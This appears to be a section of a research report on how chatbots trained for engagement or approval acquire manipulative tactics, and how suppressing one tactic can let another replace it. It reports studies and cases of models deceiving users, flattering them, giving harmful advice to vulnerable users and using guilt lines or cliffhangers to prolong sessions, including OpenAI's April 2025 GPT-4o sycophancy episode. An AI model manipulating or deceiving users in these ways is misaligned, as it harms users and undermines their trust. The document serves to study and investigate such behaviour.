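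El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who chose the trained Llama model's version in 56 percent of 925 comparisons. That model misrepresented products in 2.6 percent of its pitches, compared with 2.3 percent before training. Repeated measurements of the untrained model varied by more than this 0.3-point difference, so people may have preferred the new descriptions for reasons other than misrepresentation.

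This experiment suggests that telling a model to be truthful offers little protection if training rewards whatever the audience prefers. In most cases, the forbidden conduct increased. Populist rhetoric could count as a form of influence the instruction didn't forbid, since a statement can be populist without being false, and it rose alongside disinformation rather than replacing it. The experiment doesn't isolate substitution, because it compares models before and after training without testing what the instruction to be truthful changed.

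*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides much stronger evidence about persuasion, because it reports tests on real people. Nearly 77,000 participants took part in three experiments with 19 language models, some of which the researchers had trained specifically to persuade. This training made models as much as 51 percent more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them as much as 27 percent more persuasive. The researchers also checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

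That experiment doesn't isolate substitution either, because it tested ways to increase persuasion, not the effect of a ban. But it does make one part of the training route more plausible, because if less accurate models persuade people better, rewarding persuasion could favour inaccuracy without anyone intending it.

### A trading agent that stopped spoofing

Sometimes a ban in training works. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd studied an agent that traded in a simulated stock market. He first trained a separate program to recognise spoofing, using examples from a trader he had programmed to spoof. When the agent was rewarded only for profit, it discovered spoofing by itself. After Byrd used the recogniser to adjust the agent's rewards, it stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have by spoofing.

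Unlike the booking chatbot, the agent could still earn a good reward honestly. It also had far fewer possible actions than a chatbot has possible replies, and so fewer ways to get around the recogniser. A companion chatbot rewarded for session length is closer to the booking case, at least when a user says goodbye, because an honest farewell ends the session.

The table compares the experiments. Its last column concerns only what they show about substitution, and some are better evidence on other questions.

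| Study | Ban | What followed | Evidence of substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, booking | A filter discarded conversations it judged harmful | Lies about bookings stopped, and the chatbot talked users out of booking | Moderate: trained with and without the filter, but with simulated users and a small model |
| Williams and colleagues, therapy and politics | The same kind of filter | Harmful advice and extreme agreement returned | None: the banned conduct itself came back |
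| Baldo and colleagues, changing penalties | The program added penalties as it found bad habits | Fewer bad habits and a better benchmark score | Some evidence against complete substitution |
| Baldo and colleagues, retrained preference model | About 15,000 pairs discouraged known habits | Some old habits and some new ones, such as curt endings | Weak: no count of the new habits before retraining, and many are matters of style |
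| El and Zou | An instruction to stay truthful | More deception in most tests | None: the instruction did not suppress deception |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | None | More persuasion and less accuracy | None: no ban to test |
| Byrd | A recogniser adjusted the reward to discourage spoofing | Profitable trading without spoofing | A counter-case, from a simulated market |

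## What if nobody planned the influence but the company kept it?

The booking chatbot that learned to talk users out of their plans never served real customers, but when a company trains a chatbot for the public, its staff read samples of the replies, compare versions on real users and decide what to release. If training produces influence that nobody planned, someone may notice it, and the company then has to decide whether to keep it.

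Whether anyone designed a tactic is therefore a separate question from whether anyone knew about it at release.

| | Known at release | Not known at release |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | Firm A's cliffhanger | A freelancer once wrote cliffhangers into a file of farewells, and a new team reuses the file without reading it |
| **Not designed** | ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, by several employees' account | Firm B's cliffhanger |

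The freelancer is invented, and such cases are probably rare, since a designed tactic usually has a designer nearby who can explain it.

Planning and knowledge both come in degrees. A designer can write one cliffhanger, write twenty farewells and use a test to choose among them, tell the model to "be engaging" and leave the wording to it, or only choose session length as the reward. With each successive option, she decides less about the tactic. Knowledge can range from a tester's vague unease to a report with figures. Firms A and B are at opposite ends of this range, and the best-documented real case lies between them.

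### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In spring 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. The company tested a handful of the best candidates on some of its users. Users preferred the answers of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

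The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial individually, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later concluded that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also concluded that the ratings had probably made the problem worse, because users' ratings can favour agreeable answers.

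OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but no release test measured it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but hadn't yet built release tests from that research. The tests it did run mostly gave good results.

OpenAI asks experienced employees to chat with each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them thought HH felt slightly off. The company gave more weight to the favourable figures and released HH, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

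The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and users began complaining right away. One user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. A few days later it promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try models early, and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release even when A/B tests look good.

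A written rule, a set of tests and a team of experienced readers had failed to stop influence that nobody seems to have planned. As far as the public accounts show, the restraint on flattery had weakened and OpenAI had not suppressed another tactic for flattery to replace, so this was not substitution.

### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and three of its employees give different accounts of how clearly anyone had identified the problem before the release. The company says it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag it because some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if the channel wasn't part of the formal testing. But OpenAI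 describes overriding a vague feeling, when according to the employees some staff had already identified the problem as sycophancy.

The accounts also differ on the restored version. OpenAI said it gave more balanced responses, but according to the Times, this version, called GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote after the HH release that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company didn't want to go back any further because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding.

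### What has happened since

GPT-5, which was less validating than GPT-4o, became the default model in August 2025. Some users were so upset at losing GPT-4o that OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers, as Futurism's *What Obsession?* describes. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

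By November 2025, the Times had found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. This count can't establish how many of the crises the chatbot caused, which courts are now considering in individual cases. OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a single California proceeding by June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

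State governments have also sued. A complaint that the Florida Attorney General's Office filed on 1 June 2026 alleges that ChatGPT's sycophancy "was designed to manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations". OpenAI says the flattery was unintended. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that later in June, 42 attorneys general demanded records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged. OpenAI said it was cooperating.

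Eight more states sued on 14 October. In a press release quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), Arizona accused OpenAI of "deploying manipulative design tactics and embedding a trained tendency toward agreement". The first accusation resembles firm A's conduct and the second resembles firm B's, except that "embedding" implies that the company did so on purpose. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them, according to Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) noted that no court had established the states' allegations as of mid-October.

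ChatGPT has since shown another habit, much closer to a cliffhanger. In March 2026, OpenAI adjusted a newer model, GPT-5.3 Instant, so that fewer replies would end with teasers such as "you'll never believe". Users had complained that these were annoying and meant to keep them engaged, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT’s Teaser-Style Follow-Ups*. OpenAI had launched the model earlier that month with a promise of less cheerleading. If teasers had increased because the company suppressed flattery, that would be substitution, but no public evidence shows when the teasers began or what caused them. OpenAI also acted to reduce them after users complained, so this is not a case of a company keeping an influence it had noticed.

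### Selection by A/B test

Training shaped HH, but OpenAI also compared it with other candidates on real users before releasing it. Comparisons like this can spread a tactic even if nobody designed it and training didn't reward it.

Suppose a company makes ten versions of its chatbot before every release. Nobody is aiming for cliffhangers, but because of small differences in data and instructions, some versions use them more than others. On average, a version answers 10 percent of farewells with a cliffhanger, and the standard deviation, a measure of the spread, is 4 percentage points. The company releases whichever version has the longest sessions. If cliffhangers lengthen sessions, the winner will probably use them more than the average version does. When the differences follow a bell curve, the expected rise per release is

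rise = *ρ* × *σ* × *m*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the cliffhanger rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between a version's cliffhanger rate and its measured session length. The last term, *m*, is the expected gap between the longest of the ten session lengths and the average, about 1.54 standard deviations. If *ρ* is 0.5, each release raises the cliffhanger rate by about 3.1 percentage points. If the company builds each new set of ten versions from the previous winner, and the versions vary as much as before, cliffhangers will reach about 41 percent of farewells after ten releases. Farmers similarly raised milk yields by breeding from their best cows, long before anyone knew about genes.

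A ban on guilt lines can speed this up. Suppose guilt lines account for half of the variation in session length between versions, cliffhangers for a quarter and everything else for the rest. If these influences are independent, *ρ* is the square root of the cliffhangers' share, which gives the 0.5 used above. If the company removes every guilt line to comply with the ban, cliffhangers account for half of the remaining variation. The correlation rises to about 0.71, and each release adds 4.4 points instead of 3.1. After ten releases, cliffhangers would make up about 54 percent of farewells instead of 41. The extra 13 points are substitution, even though nobody planned it and no gradient produced it.

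These figures are invented, and real versions would not vary so neatly. A short test on few users would give noisy results, which lowers *ρ*. If the company compared only two versions each time, *m* would be 0.56, and each release before the ban would add 1.1 points.

Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher turned whistleblower, describes a similar habit there in *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), his written answers to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He says teams split product decisions into very small pieces, measured each over a short period and chose whatever quickly raised engagement. He argues that this misses harm, because the safety of a product is not simply the sum of its parts.

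### Does keeping the influence make it deliberate?

Suppose a grocer buys a scale that reads 5 percent too heavy. At first he overcharges his customers by accident. If he discovers the fault and keeps using the scale because it brings in more money, most people would say he is cheating his customers from then on.

The same reasoning applies to *knowing retention*, which means keeping an unplanned form of influence in a product after noticing it. Once someone knows what the influence does to users and has the power to remove it at a reasonable cost, leaving it in place is a choice. If firm B's engineers had read a report on their chatbot's cliffhangers six months ago and done nothing, they could hardly defend themselves by saying that the cliffhangers had emerged from training. The argument applies only from the time they noticed the cliffhangers, so it doesn't make their emergence in training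 deliberate.

A company could object that nobody knew enough. One team may know about the new reward signal, another that users are returning more often, and a third that the chatbot has started to gush, without anyone putting these facts together. Lawsuits over social media already raise the question of who knew what. In August 2026, a judge ordered Meta to hand over metadata linking some internal documents to specific people, in a case that several states had brought against the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). Scattered knowledge would be a poor excuse for the release of HH, because OpenAI says it weighed the testers' unease against the test results. OpenAI would do better to argue that the unease was too vague to act on.

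Engagement figures also don't identify a tactic. They might show that people came back more often to one version, but not that it was flattering them. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful, and people do return to useful things. A company that sees a higher return rate therefore doesn't yet know that its model is manipulating people, but it has a reason to read some conversations, especially when testers have already complained. If it decides not to read any, it is at least partly responsible for not knowing.

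The hardest cases are those where the influence comes with real benefits. GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and some users found GPT-5 colder than GPT-4o and felt they had lost a friend. A company may keep a version for these benefits and regret the flattery. How far this excuses the company depends on how hard it is to separate the influence from the benefits. Firm B could remove its cliffhangers without losing anything users would miss. OpenAI took until August to replace GPT-4o with a less validating default, and outsiders can't easily judge whether it could have done so sooner. Some of the attachment to GPT-4o may also have come from the flattery, and if so, it is unclear how much of that attachment should count as a benefit.

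OpenAI still appears to have knowingly kept the influence when it returned to GG, since Altman acknowledged the flattery and the company went on offering the model. But OpenAI reportedly returned to GG for its other abilities, so the evidence doesn't show that it wanted to manipulate anyone. OpenAI knew much more about the risks when it brought GPT-4o back in August, but this time subscribers had asked for that model by name.

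### Is choosing the reward already a plan?

Some critics would say the company made its choice much earlier. If manipulation is a well-known way to hold people's attention, training a chatbot to hold attention could count as a plan to manipulate.

Philosophers and lawyers distinguish between what people intend and what they merely foresee. A dentist foresees that drilling will hurt but intends only to repair the tooth. One test is whether the plan would have failed without the effect. The dentist's plan would still succeed if the patient felt nothing. Firm B's engineers would also have got what they wanted if users had stayed longer because the conversation was better, so they intended long sessions but not manipulation. Firm A's designer did intend manipulation, because her plan depended on the cliffhanger.

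But the comparison with the dentist is too generous to firm B, because cliffhangers make the sessions longer, while pain doesn't help repair a tooth. The engineers are more like a sales manager who tells his staff to get signatures and adds that he doesn't want to know how. He doesn't intend any particular lie, but he has good reason to expect some. Lawyers would probably call this recklessness, which roughly means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Florida's complaint allows for recklessness, alleging that designing ChatGPT to act like a friend to adolescents was "reckless" at best and "willful" at worst.

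How reckless a company is depends on what it could foresee. OpenAI had some early warnings. In 2020, its staff looked into Replika, a companion app that used OpenAI's technology and some of whose users had fallen in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the technology with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A researcher had warned of "sycophant models" by 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

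These warnings were fairly general. There is no public evidence that the people who added the thumbs-up signal expected it to make HH so flattering, and they had an ordinary reason to use it, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Approval is also a different goal from time spent. Firm B has less of an excuse, because it rewarded session length directly and kept that reward even after it had led to the guilt lines. Choosing that reward the first time was not a plan to manipulate users, but the engineers have less reason to be surprised each time they penalise one tactic and another replaces it.

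### The incentive not to look

If a company is liable only for harm it knows about, it has a reason not to find out. Suppose, again with invented figures, that there is a 40 percent chance that a chatbot's influence is seriously harming users. A study that would settle the question costs €1 million, removing the influence costs €6 million in lost revenue, and liability costs €20 million. The table shows the expected cost of each choice if the authorities catch every company that is liable.

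| Rule | Don't look | Look, and remove any harmful influence |
|---|---|---|
| Liable only for known harm | 0 | 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 |
| Liable for harm, known or not | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.4 |

Ignorance costs the company nothing under the first rule, but under the second, which makes it liable for its effects on users, looking for harm is cheaper than staying ignorant. The second rule works only if the authorities are fairly good at finding harm themselves. If they caught a quarter of the companies that were liable, ignorance would have an expected cost of only 2, and the company still wouldn't look. In this example, the authorities would have to catch more than 42.5 percent to make looking cheaper.

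Most of the evidence that companies respond to this incentive concerns social media companies and is disputed. Sattizahn told the Senate that Meta's lawyers blocked whole studies because having the knowledge would be "risky" for the company, and that they edited the results of nearly all the reports he published after 2021. Meta denies that its lawyers edit results, and says it has approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022.

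There is a similar dispute about Project Mercury, a study Meta ran in 2020 with the survey firm Nielsen. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), school districts suing Meta allege that it shut the research down after finding this. Meta's spokesperson, quoted in Legal Reader, said the study was a pilot and ended because it hadn't overcome expectation effects. People who expect to feel better without Facebook may report that they do, which is a serious weakness in the study but also a reason to design a better one.

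Two juries found against Meta in March 2026. The Daily Upside's *Lawsuit Losses May Make Meta’s AI Pivot an Existential Necessity* reports that the New Mexico jury faulted the company for not telling users about safety concerns, while the Los Angeles jury found it negligent in deploying features that fed addiction. The New Mexico finding could discourage companies from looking for harm, because a company can't be blamed for hiding a concern it never had, although the Los Angeles finding could push them to look, since a company can be negligent about a risk it should have discovered. The National CIO Review's *Meta’s Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* warns that companies may become less willing to study harm if they see their own research as a legal liability.

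OpenAI's behaviour suggests that companies do not always act on this incentive. The company was already facing a wrongful-death suit when, after releasing GPT-5, it analysed a sample of conversations and published the results. About 0.07 percent of users, equivalent to 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

American law is still unsettled on whether chatbot companies are liable for effects they did not know about. Claims over defective products often don't require proof that the maker was at fault, but OpenAI argues in lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In another suit over the same shooting, it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The rulings could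 influence how much a company's knowledge matters in cases about engagement tactics, although neither dispute is about them.

Under liability for effects, a company may have to pay for harm that even a careful developer would not have predicted. The people suing would still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm, and the company's own research could help them do that. Companies would therefore have less reason to look for harm than the table suggests, unless the law gives some protection to those that report what they find.

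## Can an investigator tell which route was taken?

Florida's attorney general and OpenAI disagree about whether anyone designed ChatGPT's flattery, and nobody could settle the matter by reading the replies. An investigator in such a case has to find the unlisted influence and find out where it came from. The chatbot's replies and its users' behaviour are the main evidence that the influence exists, but they rarely show where it came from, since firms A and B sent their users the same words.

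### Finding the influence

Investigators can test for a known tactic directly, for example by saying goodbye to a chatbot 200 times and counting how often it replies with a cliffhanger. For tactics nobody has described yet, they need an *effect measure*, a measurement of what happens to users' beliefs, choices or time, whatever tactic the chatbot used.

Small effects take a lot of users to detect. Suppose an investigator randomly gives some users the suspect chatbot and others a version without the influence, then compares how many in each group renew their subscriptions. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

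*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *p* is the share of users who would renew anyway, and *d* is the difference the influence makes. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If *p* is one half, the formula simplifies to 3.92/*d*².

| Influence | Users studied | Average difference | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
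| Moves everyone by 1 point | Everyone | 1 point | 39,000 |
| Moves 2 percent of users by 30 points | Everyone | 0.6 points | 109,000 |
| Moves 2 percent of users by 30 points | Only the susceptible | 30 points | 44 |
| Moves 2 percent of users by 30 points | A group of whom half are susceptible | 15 points | 175 |

The second row resembles the therapy chatbot that learned to give harmful advice to a vulnerable 2 percent of users. An investigator who could recognise those users would have to screen about 4,400 people to find the 88 needed for two groups, which is still far easier than studying 218,000. But they may be hard to recognise, because a model can target users based on signs that no investigator would think to check.

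A company with millions of users can run a test of this size whenever it likes, but outside researchers usually can't. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) illustrates this with a field experiment that randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second used an unmodified chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

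If the groups were about equal, each had about 1,050 people, and by the formula the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was about 6 points. The 21-point effect is well above that, but a 1-point difference could easily be chance. Researchers can detect smaller differences by using a finer attitude scale and asking people's opinions beforehand. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with language models, the control group's opinions before and after correlated at 0.94. A correlation that high cuts the required sample by almost nine-tenths, though opinions recorded eight weeks apart would probably correlate less strongly.

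The experiment is good evidence that covert persuasion has little effect on the average person's view of a policy, but it doesn't rule out a large effect on a few people. An investigator would also see an average shift of 1 point if the chatbot moved 2 percent of users (about 21 people in a group of 1,050) by 50 points and didn't affect anyone else. Nothing in the published result suggests that this happened.

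Detection also gets harder with time. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 percent of the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation remained a month later. An effect that has shrunk to 40 percent of its original size takes about six times as many people to detect.

### Traces of each route

An investigator can't identify the route from even a precise measure of the effect, because both instructions and training can make a model more persuasive. The investigator has to look for traces of how the influence arose, for example in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a company gives its model before every conversation.

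| Trace | Suggests | Who can see it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design document describing the tactic | Deliberate route | The company, and regulators with legal powers | The team may never have built what the document describes |
| System prompt asking for the tactic | Deliberate route | The company; outsiders only if it leaks | A vague line such as "be engaging" may trigger a habit that training created |
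| Named experiment on farewells | Deliberate route | The company, regulators and whistleblowers | Staff may have run it to find a harm and remove it |
| Appearance just after a new rule | Deliberate route | Anyone with dated conversations from before and after | A penalty added to comply with the rule can cause the same change |
| Identical, scripted wording | Deliberate route | Anyone who collects enough replies | Training can also make a model repeat a stock phrase |
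| Growth across model versions | Training route | The company; outsiders who kept records of each release | Designers may expand a planned tactic gradually |
| Dependence on one reward signal | Training route | The company, or an auditor who can retrain the model | Someone may have chosen the signal for this effect |
| Varied wording with the same purpose | Training route | Anyone who collects enough replies | A designer may have told the model to improvise |
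| Concentration on certain users | Training route | The company; outsiders with many test accounts or donated conversations | The company may have targeted those users on purpose |

Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, since a new rule can set off both routes at once. But a company can edit a prompt overnight, whereas a trained habit normally arrives with a new version of the model. If cliffhangers appear on a day when the model didn't change, somebody probably edited the prompt or something else outside the model. An edit is also the probable explanation if a tactic appears only in the countries or age groups where a law applies, provided that all users get the same model.

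Most of the stronger evidence of which route was taken is inside the company. Gunawan, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging interdisciplinary methods for evidence collection in enforcement*, compared the methods of 79 academic studies of dark patterns with the evidence in seven enforcement cases. Regulators could obtain staff emails, training materials and records of customer calls, which researchers normally can't see. Researchers may not see them even after the case, because legal procedure often requires such evidence to be destroyed. Academics have long warned that a dark pattern doesn't in itself show malicious intent, but according to Gunawan and colleagues, internal documents in some cases revealed a calculated strategy or explicit instructions from managers to designers.

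### What the companion apps' goodbyes can show

The audit of companion apps by De Freitas and colleagues shows what an investigator can learn from replies alone. Their simulated user said goodbye 200 times on each of six apps, each time after exchanging four messages with a companion. The researchers used new accounts or fresh conversations so that earlier chats couldn't affect the result. Two people then checked each reply for manipulation and sorted the manipulative ones into six categories.

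On PolyBuzz, 59 percent of replies were manipulative, compared with 57 percent on Talkie, 31 percent on Replika, 26.5 percent on Character.ai and 13.5 percent on Chai. Flourish, the wellness app, gave no manipulative replies. With 200 farewells per app, chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between PolyBuzz and Chai.

This is strong evidence for the first task. The tactics appeared after only four exchanges, so they didn't depend on a long relationship. The researchers concluded that the tactics were part of the apps' default behaviour, though a default can come from either a prompt or training.

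De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's clean record as support for their assumption that design intent matters. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six apps without paid add-ons at the time. Its record fits the deliberate route and the training route equally well, because its designers had less reason to write a clingy farewell, and a company with less to gain from long sessions is less likely to reward them in training. Flourish is also only one app, and it may differ from the others in many ways, including its underlying model.

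Some of the replies may have come from neither route. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters. Character.ai advertises characters created by its users, and a character written as a possessive boyfriend may try to stop people from leaving because of how the user wrote him. About 50 of the 374 manipulative replies involved physical or coercive restraint, such as a companion that "grabs you by the arm", which reads more like role play than a growth team's work.

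The mix of tactics is another clue. About 128 of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, more than twice as many as used cliffhangers and other appeals to the fear of missing out. Yet in the researchers' experiment, the cliffhanger held people more than twice as long as "You're leaving already?" did. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average rating was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 70 after the guilt line, but the cliffhanger didn't raise it.

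Thorough A/B testing or a strong reward for session length should therefore have favoured cliffhangers. The apps used weaker tactics more often, which suggests that they had not been optimised much in either way and that many replies imitated how people talk in fiction and online. This is only a hint, since regular users may react differently.

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the behaviour came from optimising the model, from developers' prompts or from a side effect of fine-tuning. They also leave open whether the designers knew how common it was.

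### Three tests on the model itself

The simplest test for an investigator with access to the model is to remove the system prompt and say goodbye again. If the cliffhangers disappear, the prompt was producing them, and the investigator can check whether it asks for them. If they continue, they come from the model itself or from other software around it. That makes the training route more likely but doesn't establish it, because a team could have written cliffhangers and trained the model to imitate them.

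Research on persuasion shows that this test can come out either way. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models persuaded people when researchers told them to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect without that instruction. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers removed the instruction to persuade from a model that discussed conspiracy theories with people, but still let it offer facts and counterarguments. Belief in the theories still fell by 11.6 points, and the estimated difference from the version with the instruction was only about half a point. This was ordinary persuasion with evidence, but it shows that a model can remain influential after the instruction is removed. An investigator therefore has to test the product in question rather than rely on results from another.

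The second test compares *checkpoints*, the copies of a model that developers save during training. The investigator gives each one the same prompt and farewells. If cliffhangers become steadily more common during reinforcement learning, training was probably reinforcing them. If they rise suddenly after the company added example conversations, the investigator would look next at whoever wrote the examples. If the earliest checkpoint already used cliffhangers as often as the final one, the model probably learned them from the human text it was first trained on.

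*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) compares a small model before and after reinforcement learning, and also with Claude Haiku 4.5. The trained model opened about 80 percent of its conversations by asking about the other person's concerns, then asked far fewer questions as the conversation went on. The untrained version also asked fewer questions over time, but it proposed far fewer concrete plans and more often left the decision to the other person. Nobody had told the trained model to proceed in stages. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers had only prompted, followed a similar pattern, so an investigator who saw only the conversations could not have told which of the two had learned it from this training.

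The third test is to retrain the model without the suspect signal. At firm B, the investigator would vary both the reward for session length and the penalty on guilt. The earlier worked example, with β at 0.05, gives the following numbers of cliffhangers per hundred farewells, if nothing else in the reward favours any type of reply:

| | No penalty on guilt | Penalty on guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Session length rewarded | 22 | 53 |
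| Session length not rewarded | 5 | 5 |

The reward makes cliffhangers more common with or without the penalty. The penalty has an effect only when the company rewards session length, and the rise from 22 to 53 is the substitution. This is the best evidence of the three because only the suspected cause changes.

Retraining the model without rewarding session length is also the most expensive test. Two training runs can produce different habits by chance, so the investigator would need several runs with that reward and several without it. A smaller model would be cheaper to retrain but might not learn the same tactics. If the retrained model still used cliffhangers, another signal might be rewarding them, such as a count of how often users come back the next day.

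Experiments on the model can show, at best, what effect the reward had. They can't reveal whether an engineer chose to reward session length because she expected that to produce cliffhangers.

### What the Amazon documents showed

Internal documents can help show what a company's staff intended and knew, as in the US case against Amazon over its Prime subscriptions. The case didn't concern AI or substitution, but it depended partly on that kind of evidence. The Federal Trade Commission's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that Amazon and three of its executives had knowingly enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

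Amazon's online cancellation process, which it called "Iliad", required members to confirm their decision on three successive pages. An outsider clicking through those pages could not have established the project's goal. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) quotes an internal document that gives the goal as improving Amazon's "ability to retain members who attempt to cancel their membership".

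Keeping members is an ordinary business goal, and a company can pursue it with an honest offer. The law required a "simple" way to cancel. Amazon had evidence that customers could find, understand and complete the cancellation process, and the judge left it to a jury to decide whether the process was simple.

The documents were better evidence that people knew about unintended enrolment than that anyone had designed the process to cause it. One included the line "customers sign up without knowing they did", and another referred to unintended enrolment as "an unspoken cancer". The executives testified that they did not believe the process was deceptive, and several employees testified that few customers had enrolled by accident. A frank memo proves what its author thought, but it doesn't prove that every manager agreed with it or read it.

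Records of rejected alternatives can be more revealing. The FTC alleged that the executives did not adopt simpler ways to cancel that staff had developed, and that a memo had advised against clarifying enrolment because of the "shock" to business performance. At a chatbot company, a similar record would be good evidence that the company knowingly kept a tactic, even if training had produced it.

Regional differences were also informative. Amazon relabelled a misleading cancellation button in 2021, partly because of concerns from the European Commission, but didn't make the change in the United States until October 2022. Somebody must have decided when each group of customers would get the clearer button.

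Before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before showing them Prime's terms. The order of the pages was enough to prove the violation, so the judge needed no evidence of intent. Knowledge mattered more for the executives. According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), the judge found that two of the three would be liable if Amazon was, because they had known about the problems or been recklessly indifferent to them.

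Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025, on the fourth day of the trial, so the jury never reached a verdict. The FTC said $1.5 billion of that would go to customers. The company did not admit wrongdoing (Inside Retail, *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members*), and its spokesman said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (PBS, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*).

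A chatbot case would be harder in one respect. Someone had to build Iliad's web pages, but a chatbot can start using cliffhangers without anyone designing them, so firm B would have no design document. Investigators could instead use the reward settings, the description of the penalty, test reports and users' complaints. The dates on these records could show when the cliffhangers began and when staff first knew about them.

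### Two ways to be wrong

An investigator may easily mistake deliberate substitution for unplanned substitution if a company trains its model on cliffhangers that designers wrote. Much like firm B's model, this one would vary its wording, use cliffhangers even without a system prompt, and show them only in later checkpoints. Only the training data and the people who wrote it would reveal the plan. If the investigator missed them, the company would probably get a smaller fine and promise to adjust its reward, while the designers kept their target and started on the next tactic.

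An investigator can also make the opposite error and mistake an accident for a plan. A line like "Please don't leave, I need you!" sounds deliberate, and asking the chatbot why it said this won't help, because a model's explanations of its own output are unreliable. A company that accepts blame for a plan nobody made might dismiss a designer but leave the training reward unchanged, so training would keep producing the same influence.

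An investigator should weigh a trace by how much more often it occurs on one route than on the other. Suppose the two routes seem equally likely at first, and varied wording turns up in 90 percent of training-route cases and 60 percent of deliberate ones. Finding it raises the probability of the training route only to 60 percent. Now suppose a document asking for the tactic turns up in 40 percent of deliberate cases and in 1 percent of training-route cases, because someone proposed the idea but nobody built it. Starting again from equal odds, finding such a document makes the deliberate route about 98 percent likely.

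Not finding such a document is much weaker evidence. On the same invented figures, it raises the probability of the training route from 50 to 62 percent. An investigator who treated every case without a document as an accident would be wrong in 38 percent of them, and more often if companies learned not to put their plans in writing.

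## What reduces substitution by training?

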